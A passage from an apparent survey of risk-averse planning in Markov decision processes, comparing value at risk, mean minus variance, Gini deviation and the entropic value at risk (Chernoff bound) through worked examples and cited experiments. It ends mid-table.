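The most obvious fault of VaR is that it ignores how bad the outcomes below the percentile are. At α = 5%, the planner chooses C, and she would still choose it if its 4% chance of losing 400 became a 4% chance of losing 4 million. At α = 3%, she chooses B instead. Her exposure to a huge loss therefore depends on a small difference in α, and she may have had no strong reason to pick one value over the other.

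This also leads VaR to violate the independence axiom. At 5% the planner prefers C to B. Suppose each plan has a 2% chance of being replaced by a certain loss of 100. The probability of a loss under C rises to 5.9%, which lowers its 5th percentile to −100, while B's stays at 50. She now prefers B, although both plans were given the same chance of the same loss.

Combining risks causes another problem, because two departments could each pass a company's risk limit while the company as a whole failed it. If two independent ventures each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise break even, the 5th percentile of each is 0. The probability that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, so the 5th percentile of the two together is −100.

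VaR can penalise diversification even when the total stake is the same. A single venture at double the stake loses 200 with probability 0.04, so its expected loss is 8, the same as the pair's. Splitting the money between two ventures makes some loss more likely but reduces the probability of losing 200 from 4% to 0.16%. The 5th percentile is 0 for the single venture and −100 for the pair, so a planner using VaR would put everything into one venture. Risk measures that never penalise diversification in this way, and meet a few other conditions, are called coherent, and VaR is not one of them.

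A fixed target can also encourage desperate gambles. Suppose a planner needs 100 more points at the last step. She can take 90 for certain or accept a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.01 and loses 1,000 otherwise. The gamble has an expected return of −989, but she takes it because 90 points would leave her short. Once a target is out of reach, every action has the same value. If the traveller needs 70 points and has missed her connection with 20, neither standby nor a new ticket can get her to 70, so the criterion rates them equally.

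A limit on the worst acceptable return, like the one in Ermon and colleagues' method, removes the largest losses. If the planner rules out returns below −100, C is no longer allowed and she chooses B under the 5th-percentile criterion. The limit does not help her distinguish between the outcomes it still permits.

### When only the target matters

For some plans, missing the target by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot. Haase and Kiefer point out that someone who doesn't want to be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. Suppose walking always takes 30 minutes, while the bus takes 15 minutes with probability 0.9 and an hour with probability 0.1. The bus averages 19.5 minutes, but if she has to catch the last train in 35 minutes, taking the bus gives her a one in ten chance of missing it. If there is no other way home that night, missing the train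 by one minute is as bad as missing it by 25.

In such a case the threshold probability is an expected utility, with u = 1 for any return at or above the target and u = 0 below it. It therefore satisfies all four axioms, including independence. The desperate gamble is reasonable under this utility function. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute of a cup final can send its goalkeeper forward, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

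The planner can test whether this describes her by asking what she would give up to miss the target by less. The passenger trying to catch the last train would give up nothing. Someone saving for retirement would much rather end up 1% short of her target than lose all her savings, so a percentile or threshold probability is useful for describing her plan but dangerous to optimise on its own.

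## Mean minus variance

Unlike a percentile, variance takes every outcome into account. It is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, so distant outcomes get extra weight. Plan C's loss of 400, for example, accounts for 96% of its variance. A planner can therefore score each plan by

E[X] − λ Var(X)

where X is the return and λ is the amount of expected return she would give up to remove one unit of variance.

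The economist Harry Markowitz introduced the trade-off between mean and variance in 1952 for investors dividing their money among several securities. Xia (2017) explains in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a portfolio with a high expected return usually also carries a high risk, so people look for the lowest variance that comes with an acceptable mean. These portfolios form the efficient frontier.

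The criterion needs only each plan's mean and variance and a single weight, λ. At λ = 0.01, D scores 63.75, B scores 50, A scores 44 and C scores about −31. These are the same values that approximated exponential utility at β = 0.02. A comes first if λ is below about 0.0034, B if λ is above 0.032, and D in between. C never comes first, because D has a higher mean and a lower variance.

For a single decision, the calculation is easy even with infinitely many options. Suppose the planner can put a fraction w of her money into plan A and the rest into B. The mean is 50 + 30w and the variance is 3600w², so at λ = 0.01 her score is 50 + 30w − 36w². The score is highest at w = 30/72, or about 42% in A. With many securities she also needs to know how their returns vary together, but the score is still a quadratic function of the fractions.

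Variance also favours diversification, which VaR can penalise. With the two ventures described earlier, putting all the money into one gives a variance of 1,536, and splitting it gives 768. The expected loss is the same either way, so the planner splits her money.

### When a possible gain lowers the score

Variance counts a return far above the mean as heavily as one equally far below it. Suppose plan E returns 50 with probability 0.9 and 250 with probability 0.1. It never returns less than plan B's sure 50 and sometimes returns 200 more, but its variance is 3600, so it scores 70 − 36 = 34 against B's 50. E also ranks below A, which has the same variance and can lose 100. Exponential utility at β = 0.02 ranks E above B, with a certainty equivalent of about 55 against B's 50.

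The fault appears when the possible gain is large. Adding a chance p of a bonus b to a sure return raises the mean by pb and the variance by p(1 − p)b². The bonus therefore lowers the score if b exceeds 1/(λ(1 − p)), which is about 111 points for E.

A planner with this criterion can raise her score by throwing rewards away. Suppose she chooses E and decides in advance to give away 100 points if she receives 250. Her possible returns are now 50 and 150, and her score rises from 34 to 51. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a planner who has received unexpectedly large rewards may then seek losses to keep the variance small. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, likewise describe how the best policy has to minimise the expected reward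 still to come once a large reward has accumulated. They consider this undesirable because a cautious planner should avoid very low returns rather than refuse to add to high ones.

Variation in either direction is sometimes harmful. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturer who deposits material on a surface and wants all the components to be alike. But for a traveller or someone saving for retirement, a better result than expected is not a problem.

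### The variance of a whole return

The variance of a plan depends on differences between its branches, so a planner cannot work it out one branch at a time. Let s′ be the state after the first step. The law of total variance is

Var(X) = E[ Var(X | s′) ] + Var( E[X | s′] )

The term E[Var(X | s′)] is the average variance that remains once the planner knows s′. The term Var(E[X | s′]) measures how much her expected total varies across the states she might reach.

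The traveller with a tight connection shows why this matters. After a missed flight, standby has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so at λ = 0.01 it scores 1, while the new ticket scores 5. A backward recursion would therefore select the ticket and discard standby. But the scores for the whole journey are in the opposite order:

| Policy | Mean | Average remaining variance | Variance between branches | Score at λ = 0.01 |
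|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight connection, then standby | 70 | 180 | 400 | 64.20 |
| Tight connection, then ticket | 69 | 0 | 484 | 64.16 |
| Loose connection | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The ticket removes the uncertainty at the hub, but it also lowers the expected total after a missed flight from 30 to 25. This widens the gap from the 80 she gets if she catches the flight, so the variance between branches rises. The margin is small here, but for every λ between about 0.0056 and 0.0104, the best policy for the whole journey requires her to go on standby even though she would prefer the ticket judging from the hub alone.

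For a fixed policy, a recursion for the variance does exist. Matthew Sobel published formulas for the variance of a discounted return in 1982, and Xia derives a version of them. With discount factor γ and J(s) as the expected return from state s,

σ²(s) = Var( r + γJ(s′) ) + γ² Σₛ′ p(s′ | s) σ²(s′)

Here σ²(s) is the variance of the return from s, and r is the immediate reward. A planner can use the formula to evaluate a policy she already has, but not to choose actions one state at a time, because J depends on everything the policy does later. As the traveller's example shows, an action can improve the score from a later state and still make the whole plan worse.

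Xia avoids the difficulty by comparing only policies that have the same expected return from every state. J is then the same for all of them, and minimising the variance becomes an ordinary planning problem with a discount factor of γ². This restriction is severe, though, because the traveller could not compare standby with the ticket when their expected returns at the hub are 10 and 5.

### Memory and random choice

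Remembering past rewards can eliminate variance, as in the earlier example of a planner who receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses the opposite reward. Mannor and Tsitsiklis use the same gamble but also let her stop immediately with 0. If the variance must be zero, she has to stop unless she can remember the gamble's result, which lets her guarantee a total of 1.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis compare policies that use only the step and current state, policies that also use the reward collected so far, and policies that use the whole history, each with and without random choices. Random choices can help when the planner has to keep the variance within a limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and her options are a certain reward of 0 or an action whose reward has a mean and variance of 1. Without randomising, she has to take the 0. If she takes the risky action with probability 0.25 and the 0 otherwise,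 her expected reward is 0.25 and the variance is about 0.44, which is within the limit.

The full history can also help a planner who does not randomise, but only because she can use a past chance event as a source of randomness. If she can randomise, a policy based only on the step and the accumulated-reward state can do as well as any other.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Even deciding whether some policy has zero variance can be very hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this by showing that a method that always answered this question quickly could also be used to solve the subset-sum problem quickly. In the form they use, the subset-sum problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers r₁, …, rₙ can be divided into two groups with the same sum.

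They turn the list into a planning problem in which a fair coin decides whether the run ends immediately with a total of 0 or continues for n steps. At step i, the planner chooses a reward of either rᵢ or −rᵢ. Since half of all runs end with 0, the variance is zero only if the other half end with 0 too, so the numbers she takes as gains must have the same sum as those she takes as losses. With 3, 5 and 8, she can choose 3, 5 and −8, but with 3, 5 and 10, no choice of signs works.

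Subset sum is NP-complete, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of it in time polynomial in the length of the input. The planning problem is therefore at least as hard, whether or not the policy may depend on the past or choose actions at random.

The problem is harder still for policies that use only the step and state and ignore past rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is hard for these policies even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1. In their construction, the planner collects 1 or −1 on the way to a shared state, where she has to choose 1 or −1 again. If she remembers what she collected, she chooses the opposite. Otherwise, she has to arrange her earlier choices so that every route she uses into that state brings the same amount. Doing this for all the shared states at once is as hard as 3-satisfiability, a standard logic problem.

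For policies with memory, the difficulty comes from large or finely divided rewards. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K, a run of h steps can have at most 2Kh + 1 different totals. With 10 states, 20 steps and K = 100, there are at most 40,010 combinations of state and total, which is manageable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis therefore give pseudopolynomial algorithms, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards rather than in their number of digits.

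The algorithms use the formula Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])², where X is the final total. Both expectations are averages over the possible totals, so they are linear in the probabilities of those totals. Solving a linear program therefore gives the policy with the smallest E[X²] for a given mean m. Subtracting m² from that E[X²] gives the smallest variance for that mean.

A planner usually wants a mean of at least m, not exactly m, so she has to search over possible means. Mannor and Tsitsiklis divide the range into small intervals and solve a linear program for each. The answer can be slightly wrong in both mean and variance, and more accuracy takes more time. They round non-integer rewards down to a multiple of a small unit, which adds another controllable error. For zero variance, the planner can use a backward recursion, much as in minmax, to check whether she can guarantee each possible total.

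### Guessing the mean first

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, maximise mean minus variance directly. They start from the fact that, for any number y,

E[(X − y)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − y)²

The right-hand side is smallest when y equals the mean. The planner's score is therefore the highest value, over all y, of

E[ X − λ(X − y)² ]

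If a planner fixes a guess y for the mean return, the objective becomes her expected utility, with the utility function u(x) = x − λ(x − y)² for a return x. Dynamic programming can find a policy that maximises it if the state includes the reward collected so far. She then replaces y with that policy's mean return and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the traveller begins with the loose connection, so y = 60. The policy that ends with a ticket scores 63.35, the one with standby 63.20, and the loose connection 60. She switches to the ticket policy, whose mean is 69. With y = 69, standby leads by 64.19 to 64.16, so she switches to standby, whose mean is 70. With y = 70, standby still leads, and it is the best policy. She doesn't need to randomise, because Xia and Yu prove that at least one policy without random choices is always optimal when variance is penalised rather than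 limited.

The utility function also explains why she might throw rewards away, since it rises until x = y + 1/(2λ) and then falls. At λ = 0.01, any total more than 50 points above the mean is worth less to her than a slightly lower one.

The procedure can stop at the wrong policy. If only plans A and B are available and the planner begins with A, then y = 80. A scores 44 and B scores 50 − 0.01 × 30² = 41, so she keeps A, although B's true score is 50. Xia and Yu guarantee only a local optimum in general. In their numerical tests, the algorithm always found the global optimum for investment and queueing problems, but only local optima for inventory management.

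A planner can guard against this by solving the problem for many values of y. Xia and Yu consider it impractical to try every possible value, but a coarse grid is often enough. If the values are 10 points apart, one is within 5 points of the best policy's mean. At λ = 0.01, the best policy found therefore scores at most λ × 5² = 0.25 points below the optimum. If returns range from −800 to 200, this grid requires 101 runs of dynamic programming.

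The algorithm finds the global optimum if the states and actions form convex sets and the next state and the reward are linear in both. Investment over several periods fits this description, and Xia and Yu's solution agrees with the one that Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng published in 2000. In their example, an investor with a wealth of 1 can use one riskless and three risky securities over four periods. Starting from guesses between 2 and 20, the algorithm always reached an expected final wealth of about 10.1. The example confirms the calculation, but the plan begins with putting more than 26 times the investor's wealth into the risky securities, mostly with borrowed money, which no lender would allow.

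### Penalising variation between steps

Variance becomes much easier to optimise if the planner applies it to single rewards instead of their total. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, define reward volatility as

ν² = E[(r − J)²]

where r is the reward at one step, J is its average, and the expectation covers all the steps of a run, with less weight on later ones because of discounting. With J held at the policy's average, each step adds its own penalty, so the volatility has a recursion like the one for expected return. Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most ν²/(1 − γ)². A plan with a low volatility therefore has a limited return variance.

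A plan can have low return variance and still have high volatility. In the paper's example, one plan repeatedly loses 1 and then gains exactly enough to offset it, while another does the same with a loss of 10. Both are deterministic, so their return variance is zero, but the second has 100 times the volatility. That difference matters to a trader who has to report results every day. For a plan that gets one run and is judged only on its total, the volatility measure penalises variation that carries no risk.

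Bisi and colleagues tested the idea on two financial tasks. In a simulated portfolio, limiting volatility reduced return variance about as well as a method designed for that purpose. They also trained an algorithm to trade the S&P 500 share index, using daily prices from the 1980s to 2019. The algorithm achieved better combinations of return and volatility than a standard algorithm that applied an exponential utility to each reward.

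*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how volatility can mislead a learner. In its example maze, every step subtracts 1 point and reaching the goal earns a fixed reward. Raising that reward from 10 to 20 increases the volatility of a completely safe route from 10 to about 36, although the route's total is still certain. Another method for limiting volatility replaces each reward r with r − λr² + 2λry, where y is the current average reward. With λ = 0.1 and y = 0, a goal reward of 20 becomes −20. Early in training y is often negative, which lowers the modified goal reward further, and in the paper's experiments this kept the learner from reaching the goal.

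### Other measures of spread

Using the standard deviation instead of the variance makes the weight independent of the units. If all returns become ten times larger, so do the mean and the standard deviation, so the ranking stays the same. The planner still rejects plan E, whose standard deviation is 60. With a weight of 0.5, E scores 40 and B scores 50. With any weight above 1/3, adding a 10% chance of a bonus to a sure return lowers its score, whatever the size of the bonus.

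Baier and colleagues study measures that are less likely to discourage good results. Semi-variance counts only squared deviations below the mean. For plan E it is 360, compared with a variance of 3600, and at λ = 0.01 E scores 66.4, well above B. The fault remains for larger bonuses, since a 10% chance of a bonus above about 1,111 points would still lower the score. Mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean without squaring, removes the fault if its weight is at most 0.5.

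Luo and colleagues propose the Gini deviation. If X₁ and X₂ are the returns of two independent runs of the same plan, it is

GD(X) = ½ E|X₁ − X₂|

Variance is ½ E[(X₁ − X₂)²], while the Gini deviation uses the absolute gap instead of its square. With a weight of 1, the mean minus the Gini deviation equals the expected return of the worse of two independent runs. Improving an outcome cannot lower that number, so the planner never gains by throwing rewards away. The same is true for any weight up to 1. At a weight of 1, A scores 62, D 57.5, E 52, B 50 and C about 38. At a weight of 2, E scores 34 and again falls below B.

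Luo and colleagues replace variance with the Gini deviation mainly because variance makes learning unstable. A policy-gradient method improves a policy by running it, estimating how small changes to it would affect the score, and adjusting it accordingly. With variance, the estimate contains squared returns, so a few large returns can dominate it. It also contains the product of the mean return and the mean's gradient, and estimating that product without bias requires two separate sets of runs. For the Gini deviation, they sort the returns from a batch of runs and calculate the gradient from the gaps between them.

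In their main maze test, a short route passes through a square that pays −15, −1 or 13 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while a slightly longer route avoids it. With a goal reward of 20, an ordinary mean-variance method learned the safe route well. Raising the goal reward to 40 made all three methods based on return variance do worse, and the volatility method, which had found the safe route with the lower reward, failed. The change affected the Gini method less. Adding 20 points to every route that reaches the goal does not change which of them has the best mean-variance score, so the result is evidence against the learning methods rather than against variance as a criterion.

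Another test used a simulated spacecraft that could land on either side of a pad, with a large random reward on the right. None of the variance methods learned to land reliably. The Gini method earned about as much as a risk-neutral one and landed on the left more often. In three simulated robot tasks, it earned higher returns than the methods based on return variance and spent less time in the region with random rewards. The volatility method also learned to avoid that region, but it failed in two other tasks where the randomness decreased as the robot moved forward.

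These results are promising, though Luo and colleagues modified the environments to make risk-averse behaviour easy to recognise. Their method also needs between 10 and 50 complete runs for each update, so a planner with only one real run would have to train it in a simulator. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compares nine measures of spread using two standard learning algorithms, and notes that there is no general proof of convergence for all nine.

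## The Chernoff bound as a link between the four criteria

Percentiles and mean minus variance are hard to optimise. Exponential utility is easier, but it requires a value of β that few people can specify. Moldovan and Abbeel connect these criteria with a Chernoff bound, an inequality that uses the average exponential penalty to put an upper limit on the probability of a low return. The planner states an acceptable probability of failure, and the method finds the corresponding β.

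### From Markov's inequality to a guaranteed return

The derivation begins with Markov's inequality. If Z is a random quantity that is never negative, then for any a > 0,

P(Z ≥ a) ≤ E[Z]/a

For example, if the average wage in a town is 30,000, at most a tenth of the workers can earn 300,000 or more, because otherwise their wages alone would push the average above 30,000.

Now let Z be the penalty exp(−βX), where X is the return. The return is z or less exactly when the penalty is at least exp(−βz), so

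P(X ≤ z) ≤ exp(βz) E[exp(−βX)]

The bound holds for every β > 0, so the planner can use whichever β makes it lowest. Plan A returns 0 or less with probability 0.1. The bound on that probability is 0.86 at β = 0.02. Its lowest value, at β ≈ 0.011, is 0.6, which is still six times the true probability.

The planner can also fix the probability and solve for the return. Write δ for the acceptable probability of failure, which was α for percentiles. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives

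z = CE(X at β) − (1/β) ln(1/δ)

where CE is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. The return is at or below this z with probability at most δ. A small β keeps the certainty equivalent close to the mean but makes the deduction large, while a large β does the opposite. The best guarantee comes from the β that balances the two:

EVaR(X at δ) = sup over β > 0 of [ CE(X at β) − (1/β) ln(1/δ) ]

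The supremum ("sup") is the maximum, or the limit if the value keeps rising as β grows. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced this quantity in 2011 and 2012 as the entropic value at risk (EVaR).

Moldovan and Abbeel published the same formula in 2012 under the name "Chernoff functional", without citing his work. They write it for a cost J and use θ = 1/β:

C(J at δ) = inf over θ > 0 of [ θ ln E[exp(J/θ)] + θ ln(1/δ) ]

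Here "inf" means the lowest value, whether reached or only approached. Substituting J = −X turns the functional into −EVaR(X at δ), so minimising it is the same as maximising EVaR.

### How the objective changes with δ

Moldovan and Abbeel's main theorem relates the functional to the older criteria. For percentiles, it guarantees only that the return is at or below EVaR with probability at most δ. EVaR is therefore never above the true percentile, but it may be far below it.

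At δ = 1 the deduction is zero, and the certainty equivalent rises to its maximum, the expected return, as β approaches 0. As δ approaches 0, ln(1/δ) grows without limit, so only a very large β keeps the deduction small. The certainty equivalent then approaches the lowest possible return, the value minmax uses.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the certainty equivalent is μ − βσ²/2. The planner therefore maximises

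μ − βσ²/2 − (1/β) ln(1/δ)

The best β is √(2 ln(1/δ))/σ, which gives

EVaR(X at δ) = μ − σ √(2 ln(1/δ))

This formula is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, not of the variance. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this an advantage because the mean and standard deviation have the same units. They also show that the formula becomes a good approximation for other distributions as δ approaches 1, where the best β is small and the higher-order terms of the certainty equivalent have little effect. In the limit, the planner maximises expected return and breaks ties by choosing the lower variance.

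The approximation is good for plan D at δ = 0.9, giving 58.5 when the exact value is 58.7. For plan A it gives 52.5 instead of 47.7, because it does not account for the skew in A's returns.

| Plan | δ → 0 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | −100 | 47.7 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | −400 | −386 | 0.3 | 56 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 58.7 | 70 |

As δ increases, the planner switches from B, the minmax choice, to D at about 0.69, and then to A, the risk-neutral choice, at about 0.97.

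But in the middle of this range, δ is hard to interpret as a probability of failure. At δ = 0.9, the guarantee for D is that it returns 58.7 or less with probability at most 90%, which is too weak to be useful when the true probability is 50%. For these four plans, δ works better as a way to set the level of caution.

### How loose the guarantee is

At δ = 0.05, three of the four plans have an EVaR equal to their worst return. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, prove that this happens exactly when the worst return has a probability of at least δ. Plan A has a 10% chance of failing, so a planner who accepts a 5% risk values it at −100.

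The same rule determines when EVaR can distinguish the careful rover from the fast one. If a successful crossing returns 0, the fast rover, which falls in about 64% of runs, has an EVaR of −1000 at δ = 5%. The careful one, which falls in 0.2%, has an EVaR of about −591. At any δ below 0.2%, both have an EVaR of −1000, so EVaR, like minmax, cannot distinguish them.

Plan C loses 400 with a probability of 4%, just under δ, so its EVaR is slightly better than its worst return. Its true 5th percentile is 75, its CVaR (the average over the worst 5% of outcomes) is −305, and its EVaR is about −386. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that the three always come in this order, with EVaR the lowest. EVaR is 461 points too low as an estimate of C's percentile, but it is a better criterion for choosing a plan than the percentile, which ranked C first because it ignored the loss.

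The gap is much smaller for a normal distribution. At δ = 0.05, the percentile is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean, CVaR 2.06 and EVaR 2.45. The true probability of a return below EVaR is about 0.7%, so a planner who asks for a 5% risk gets a much safer guarantee than she requested and may be giving up expected return for it.

### Advantages over a fixed β or a percentile

EVaR does not have exponential utility's problem with units. If every return is multiplied by ten, EVaR is too, because the optimal β becomes one tenth as large. A planner who switches from dollars to cents can therefore keep the same δ.

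EVaR also rewards diversification. For the two independent ventures described earlier, the EVaR at 5% is about −194 if a double stake goes into one and about −132 if the money is split between them. The 5th percentile wrongly ranked the double stake higher.

EVaR is coherent, which requires four properties. Stated for rewards, these are:

- Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value by that amount.
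- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the value by the same number.
- A plan that does at least as well as another in every outcome has at least as high a value.
- The value of two plans together is at least the sum of their separate values.

The third property means that a planner never gains by throwing rewards away, as she could under mean minus variance. The EVaR of plan E, which returns either 50 or 250, is never below plan B's sure 50. At δ = 0.9 or less the two are equal, so the possible 250 does not raise plan E's EVaR. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, show that when distributions are continuous, a plan that is never worse than another and sometimes better always has a strictly higher EVaR. This is not true of VaR or CVaR.

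The adjustable β has a theoretical drawback, however, because it makes EVaR violate the independence axiom of expected utility. At δ = 0.9, the planner prefers D to A. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets her chosen plan or a sure loss of 1,000. The large loss increases the spread so much that the best β falls from about 0.019 to about 0.0009, and at that β she prefers A. The EVaR of the coin toss is about −704 with A and −706 with D.

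Moldovan and Abbeel note that every policy their method selects is optimal for exponential utility at some β. This justifies each choice on its own, but β can change when the options change. A planner who accepts all four axioms should fix β in advance and give up the direct link to a probability.

### Searching over β

A backward recursion cannot optimise EVaR directly, because the best β depends on the distribution of the whole return. But the planner can choose β first and the policy second, since both choices are maximisations and their order does not matter:

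max over policies of EVaR(X at δ) = sup over β > 0 of [ max over policies of CE(X at β) − (1/β) ln(1/δ) ]

For each β, the inner problem is ordinary exponential-utility planning, which needs only the current state and step. The outer problem is a one-dimensional search over β.

That search can be hard because the outer function can have several peaks. With the four plans and δ = 0.7, the function peaks at about 50.3 at β ≈ 0.043, where D is the best plan. It falls to about 47.4 at β ≈ 0.138, where the best plan changes to B, and then rises towards 50 as β increases. A method that starts at a large β and only moves uphill would choose B instead of D.

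Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm first solves the minmax and expected-return problems to find the two ends of the range. It then tries values of β ten times larger and ten times smaller until the certainty equivalent is within a chosen precision ε of each end. This step took 10 to 15 planning runs in their experiments. Next it repeatedly tries the geometric mean of the best β so far and the next smaller one, until the improvement is less than ε.

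About (R/ε + 1) ln k grid values of β are enough for precision ε, where R is the gap between the highest expected return and the worst possible return, and k is the ratio of the largest β in the grid to the smallest. For R = 100, ε = 1 and k = 10,000, this means about 930 planning runs, one per grid value. The algorithm usually needs far fewer because it refines only the promising part of the range. The certainty equivalents do not depend on δ, so the planner can reuse them for other risk levels.

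### The grid world and the flight planner

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the algorithm on a small grid with traps and one goal. At each step the agent chose one of eight directions. It moved in that direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. The reward was 35 for reaching the goal, −35 for entering a trap and −1 for every other move. The run lasted at most 35 steps.

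As δ fell, the agent took longer routes that kept further from the traps. The 14 risk levels produced five different routes, and the algorithm needed 97 planning runs in total, about seven per level. The minmax policy moved at random because every action could eventually lead to a trap, so all actions had the same worst case. The longest detour appeared only at δ = 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰, which few people would think to choose as a probability of failure.

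The flight planner was much larger, with 124,791 state-action pairs. A state was an airport and a departure time, and the traveller could take that flight or wait. The cost was the time from the scheduled departure of the first flight to the final arrival. If she missed a connection, the airline rebooked her on a route of her choice.

For the journey from Shreveport to Puerto Rico, these were the routes if every flight was on time:

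| δ | First departure | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and above | 15:45 | Dallas, Orlando |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 10:46 | Atlanta, Newark |
| 0.2 | 12:35 | Dallas, Orlando |
| 0.1 and below | 12:35 | Dallas, New Orleans, New York |

The first and third routes use the same flights after Dallas. The more cautious traveller leaves Shreveport about three hours earlier, so she has almost five hours to change planes instead of 1 hour 40 minutes. The most cautious route has an extra connection, so in this model a journey with fewer flights is not necessarily more reliable.

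The cautious traveller's 99% guarantee of less than 16 hours 19 minutes, mentioned at the start, is probably the Chernoff value at δ = 0.01. If so, the true 99th percentile may be shorter but not longer.

To see how often risk aversion changes the plan, Moldovan and Abbeel computed policies for 500 random pairs of airports at 15 risk levels, with a precision of 10 minutes. Most pairs had a wide range of distinct policies. In a separate random sample of 200 pairs, 72 had only two distinct policies. For 41 of those 72, one of the airports had only one or two flights a day, which left the traveller few options. On average, the whole calculation took about ten times as long as planning for expected return.

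These experiments show that the method works on a large problem and changes behaviour in sensible ways. Returns also fell below the Chernoff value with probability less than δ, but the theorem guarantees this whenever the model is exact, so this result is mainly a check on the program. The experiments did not compare the policies with the best possible percentile, so they do not show how much a planner loses by optimising the bound.

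### Discounted rewards

Hau and colleagues extended the method to discounted problems. They use the recursion in which β shrinks with every step for each initial β, then choose the initial β with the highest value after the deduction.

They space the values evenly in 1/β, with a gap of ε/ln(1/δ), so the deduction changes by exactly ε from one grid value to the next. The certainty equivalent can only fall as β rises, so any β between two grid values is at most ε better than the smaller of the two. If the discounted return has a range of Δ, the grid needs roughly Δ² ln(1/δ)/(8ε²) values. With Δ = 100 and δ = 0.1, that is about 2,900 values for a precision of 1 point and about 115 for a precision of 5. In their experiments, the algorithm typically solved 20 to 50 exponential-utility problems and took less than seven seconds.

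They compared it with several other methods at δ = 0.1 on five small problems. In a gambling problem, the algorithm's EVaR was 5.34, against 2.29 for the risk-neutral policy, and in one of the two inventory problems it was 67.4 against 40.6. The gains were small in two other problems. In the fifth, a machine replacement problem, the risk-neutral policy scored slightly better even on EVaR, at −6.53 against −6.73. This is possible because the search is approximate and the scores come from simulation.

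Nested objectives, which apply the risk measure again at every step, did poorly because their caution accumulates. Nested CVaR scored zero in the inventory problem, where the risk-neutral policy scored 40.6. To see the accumulation, suppose a run has five independent rewards, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the 10% level, the CVaR of the total is about −3.9 and its EVaR is about −4.8. Nested CVaR adds the CVaRs of the five rewards and gives −8.8, although all five are very unlikely to go badly in the same run.

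Another approach tracks a changing risk level in the state, as Li and colleagues do for percentiles. Hau and colleagues showed that a published version of this approach for EVaR can compute the wrong value even for a fixed policy. They derived a correct formula for evaluating a policy, but using it to choose a policy can still miss the best one, a problem the search over β does not have.

### Runs without a fixed end

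*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) covers undiscounted runs that have no fixed length but are certain to end. They prove that EVaR has an optimal policy that doesn't change with time, whereas discounted problems can require a policy that depends on the step. Their algorithm also searches over β and solves a linear program for each value.

The gripper that fails 90% of the time has an infinite average penalty at large values of β, but its EVaR is finite because the search for the best β excludes those values. At δ = 0.05, the best β is about 0.087 and the EVaR is about −55, while the true 5th percentile is −29. Because EVaR is also finite for grippers that fail 92% and 95% of the time, the planner can now compare them.

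Su and colleagues illustrate the policies with a gambler who starts with between 1 and 7 units, all equally likely. She wins each bet with probability 0.68 and can stop at any time and keep what she has. If she goes broke, her return is −1, and the game ends when she reaches 7. At δ = 0.2 she always stops immediately. At δ = 0.4 she bets one unit at a time and stops if she falls to 1, so she never goes broke. At δ = 0.9 she makes larger bets and sometimes loses everything.

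The switch from the first policy to the second shows how strongly EVaR depends on the probability of the worst return. Betting one unit at a time leaves her with 7 about 74% of the time and with 1 about 26% of the time. Since 26% is more than 20%, this policy's EVaR at δ = 0.2 is 1. Stopping at once leaves her with 1 only when she started there, a probability of about 14%, so its EVaR is higher. But its mean is 4, compared with about 5.4 for the betting policy, and neither policy can leave her with less than 1.

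### Every policy that is optimal for some β

If EVaR is only a stand-in for a percentile, the planner need not choose the policy with the highest EVaR. She can collect all the policies that are optimal for some β, calculate the percentile or threshold probability of each, and choose the best. Marthe and colleagues call this collection the optimality front.

Small changes in β usually leave the best action unchanged, and the algorithm relies on this. If the best action leads the next best by U points of certainty equivalent, and all possible returns lie within a range of R points, that action remains the best for every β within a fraction U/R of the current value. At β = 0.02, plan D leads B by 14 points and the returns span 500, so D must stay ahead for any β within 2.8% of 0.02. This bound is very conservative, since D leads from about 0.005 to 0.138. The algorithm uses somewhat tighter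 bounds.

The algorithm starts at β = 0 and jumps to the end of each guaranteed interval. Near a point where the best action changes, that action's lead over the alternatives shrinks and the jumps get shorter, so the algorithm switches to a small fixed step. It does this for every state, working backwards from the last step of the plan and storing the distribution of the remaining reward. In one test, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a uniform grid of the same accuracy.

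Marthe and colleagues tested the front, which contained 20 policies, on a shop that can hold 10 items and faces random demand, where each policy sets how many items to order in each of 10 periods. The table gives the probability that the total return is at or below a given fraction of the highest possible mean return. "Chernoff bound" is the policy with the lowest bound on that probability, and "true optimum" is the best policy that can take into account the reward collected so far.

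| Method | 25% of best mean | 33% of best mean | 50% of best mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality front | 1.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00326 |
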